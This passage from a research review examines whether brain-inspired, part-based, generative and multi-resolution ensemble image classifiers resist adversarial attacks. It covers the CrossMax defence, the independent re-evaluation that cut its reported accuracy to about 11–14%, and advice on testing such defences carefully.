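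The evidence on attacks is the weakest part of the study. PGD normally lowers accuracy clearly more than single-step FGSM, so accuracies of 39% and 40% are suspiciously close, unless the two attacks had different perturbation budgets. Lu and colleagues also count random noise as a "black-box attack", but random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Adversarially trained networks did well against the gradient attacks, while the developmental networks did better on most ordinary degradations and took less than a quarter as much computation to train.

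Some children born with cataracts have lasting trouble recognising how parts are arranged, even after surgeons remove the cataracts. If early blur and weak contrast teach people to resist adversarial images, adults with this history should be easier to fool. Researchers could test this with the paired images that Veerabadran and colleagues used.

### Networks guided by brain recordings

Researchers can also train a network to match the brain's responses, without choosing a property to copy, and find out what the network gains. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that learn to classify ImageNet photographs while their second-to-last layer learns to match brain-scanner recordings of people looking at photographs. Each network uses recordings from one of seven visual areas.

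Networks guided by higher areas withstood PGD better than networks guided by V1. Shao and colleagues report this as the area under a curve of accuracy against attack budget, so it cannot be compared directly with the other gains, which are percentages. Guidance from random signals, or from recordings of responses to different photographs, did not give the same benefit. The gain must therefore depend on how the brain responds to particular images, not just on having a second task.

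Shao and colleagues then asked whether the guided networks were robust because they used the same level of detail as people. Subramanian and colleagues had found that people recognise objects using a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide. Across the guided and control networks, robustness correlated almost perfectly with reliance on this band (0.98) and strongly with reliance on very low frequencies (0.87).

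To test whether this reliance causes the robustness, the researchers trained new networks on images in which they had scrambled all frequencies outside a chosen band. The networks came to rely on that band, but favouring the human band made them less robust. Favouring low frequencies helped only modestly, even though it changed the networks' reliance on those frequencies far more than brain guidance had. Favouring both made them less robust than ordinary networks. The correlation of 0.98 was therefore a side effect of something else the guided networks had learned.

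Shao and colleagues suggest that this may be how the brain groups images, with each category compact and easy to separate from the others. They describe earlier work in which teaching a network only the coarse outline of this grouping broadly reproduced the robustness gains. If a coarse outline is enough, it may not need to come from brain data. One control would be to guide a network with similarity judgements from people, or from a model that has only read descriptions of the objects.

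### Parts, context and whole-image models

The coherence hypothesis suggests a different defence, in which the classifier checks that its evidence fits together. A part-based classifier first locates parts such as ears, wheels or handles, then identifies the object from those parts and their positions.

A hypothetical example shows when a part-based design helps. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of five part detectors, and an attack within the budget fools each detector on 20% of images. If the detectors fail independently, the attack fools the majority on only 5.8% of images. If it fools each detector on 60% of images, still independently, it fools the majority on 68%, so voting makes matters worse. If the detectors all fail on the same images, voting changes nothing. Part detectors trained in the ordinary way are as easy to fool as other networks, and an L∞ budget lets an attacker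 change every part at once. A part-based design therefore needs detectors that are already fairly robust and that fail for different reasons.

A context check compares an object with its surroundings. Mumuni and Mumuni describe knowledge graphs, which store facts as a subject, a relation and an object. A graph might record that crocodiles live in rivers, and a program could use that fact to question the label "crocodile" in a picture of a fruit bowl. The attacker can respond by choosing a label that fits the scene, such as "lemon", so context checks do more to limit which mistakes an attacker can cause than to prevent mistakes. They can also cast doubt on a correct label when a real crocodile is in an unlikely place, although people would recognise it once they looked properly.

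Other checks look for inconsistency in the network's behaviour. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) removes each filter in the last convolutional layer in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. It can flag an attacked image labelled "crocodile" if the filters that support the label differ from those that support it in real photographs. This is close to a test of feature coherence, and Debbi reports high detection accuracy, especially against one standard attack. But the method relies on activity that an attacker can imitate, as Sabour and colleagues showed for a whole layer. An earlier check that Debbi reviews tested whether an image's label was stable under noise and how easily an attack could change it. That check flagged many genuine images, and attackers with enough queries could still evade it.

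Generative classifiers have to account for the whole image. They contain a model of each class that can produce pictures, and they choose the class whose model comes closest to the image. Let a be the L2 distance from a photograph of bananas to the nearest picture that the banana model can produce, and b the distance to the nearest picture from the crocodile model. A perturbation δ can change either distance by at most its own length, so the crocodile model cannot win unless

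‖δ‖₂ ≥ (b − a)/2.

Suppose a classifier gives an image the label of the nearest class model, and the image is at an L2 distance of 10 from that model and 40 from the next nearest. To change the label, an attacker needs a perturbation with an L2 size of at least 15. An L∞ limit of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 color image allows at most 12.2, so the attack fails. A fooling image would be far from every model, so the classifier could reject it.

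The guarantee is weaker for photographs because the models must also reproduce everything besides the bananas. If neither model can reproduce the tablecloth, a might be 100 and b 104. The guarantee then covers only perturbations smaller than 2, while even an L∞ budget of 2/255 allows perturbations of size 3.0. The guarantee also assumes that the program finds the nearest picture each model can produce, but in practice the search is approximate, and an attacker can try to mislead it. Generative classifiers should therefore work best on simple images such as digits, which have little background to reproduce.

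In Golan and colleagues' 2020 study, models that had learned the distribution of images predicted people's ratings best, but this is far from showing that people recognise objects by mentally reconstructing the image.

### Agreement across scales and layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based a defence on disagreement between a network's layers. An attack on the network's final answer leaves good evidence for the right object in most of the earlier layers, so their defence also uses those layers to classify the image.

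Their classifier first makes four copies of the image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour, partly to imitate the eye's small movements. The network processes the copies together, and a simple classifier at each layer scores every label.

Averaging these scores would be risky, because one layer with an extreme score could outweigh the rest. Suppose two layers give "dog" 5 and "car" 0, while an attacked last layer gives "dog" 0 and "car" 20. The averages are 3.3 for "dog" and 6.7 for "car", so the attack succeeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores. "Dog" then has 0, 0 and −20, and "car" has −5, −5 and 0. Next it subtracts each label's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here. If it then takes the middle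 value for each label, "dog" wins by 0 to −5. (For the layers of one network, the actual rule takes the third-highest value instead.)

Three such networks combined scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against attacks with a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. Adding light adversarial training raised these scores to about 78% and 51%, above the best published results for both. The CIFAR-10 figures came from 128 test images, so their sampling error is about four points. Attacks on the classifier also tended to produce recognisable pictures of the target. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model will generally be robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people.

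Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested this independently in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defence with the published code and attacked 100 images from each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer PGD search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, transferred back | 32.6% | 22.2% |
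| The same, averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further standard improvements | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the defence without CrossMax. CrossMax had been masking the gradient, and adversarial images made for the copy also fooled the full defence. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence of masking when they altered the model so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found it only 60% of the time.

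They did not test the larger combination behind the 72% figure because its trained models were not public. The fair comparisons are therefore 62% with 11% on CIFAR-10 and 48% with 14% on CIFAR-100. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) gives a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version under his own adaptive attack.

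The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort discovered that its attack exceeded the 8/255 limit on changes to the image. Each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published the corrected figures above.

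Fort also showed a lecture audience two attacked images that had fooled the model and gave them a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model that a house was a road, and the audience also mistook the sea for a mountain. He argues that such cases should not count against a model. That is reasonable for those images, but two chosen examples and a short list of answers cannot show how common such cases are. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations were recognisable and others were not. Meaningful-looking attacks are therefore a poor sign of robustness, even though robust networks often produce them.

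An earlier defence of this general kind, which combined predictions from transformed copies of an image, also failed adaptive tests in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020). Most of the disagreement between layers or copies disappears when an attacker targets them all together. The remaining score of 11% to 14% is better than the zero that ordinary networks usually get at this budget, so agreement may help a little. This is weak support for the idea that people are protected by comparing scales or stages of processing, but it doesn't rule the idea out, because people's stages may be harder to fool at the same time.

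### Designing and testing such classifiers

Designers who add a human-like component should also test a plain substitute for it, as Su and Kempe did with wavelets. If the substitute does as well, the biology is not responsible for the gain. They should also switch the component off and repeat the attack at the perturbation sizes other researchers use, since the simulated V1 looked as good as adversarial training at 1/255 but far worse at 8/255. A component that fails against attacks may still be useful. The developmental training doubled accuracy in heavy noise, blur and bad weather, which a car's camera will encounter more often than attacks.

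Testers need to check the attack as carefully as the defence. Zhang and colleagues now save the final attacked images and use a separate program to measure the perturbations and classify the results, which would have caught their first error. They also planted adversarial examples that the attack should find. This is a useful check on any claim that an attack failed because the network is robust.

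Tests of a classifier that can reject images should also measure how often it rejects genuine ones, because a classifier that rejected everything would never give a wrong label. Suppose a system receives a million photographs, 100 of them attacked, and its coherence check flags 90% of the attacked images and 1% of the genuine ones. The check catches 90 attacks but raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

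A check on parts or context would also raise most of its false alarms on genuine objects that are damaged, half hidden, unusual for their kind or in a strange place, such as a sofa on a motorway or a person in a bulky costume crossing the road. Test sets should therefore include many such objects, and their rejection rate should be reported separately. An attacker might also try to cause rejections, which were much easier to cause than wrong answers in the ten-feature example.

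Rejecting an input also leaves some decisions unmade. A car that cannot identify an object in the road still has to avoid it, so it needs a way to detect objects without recognising them.
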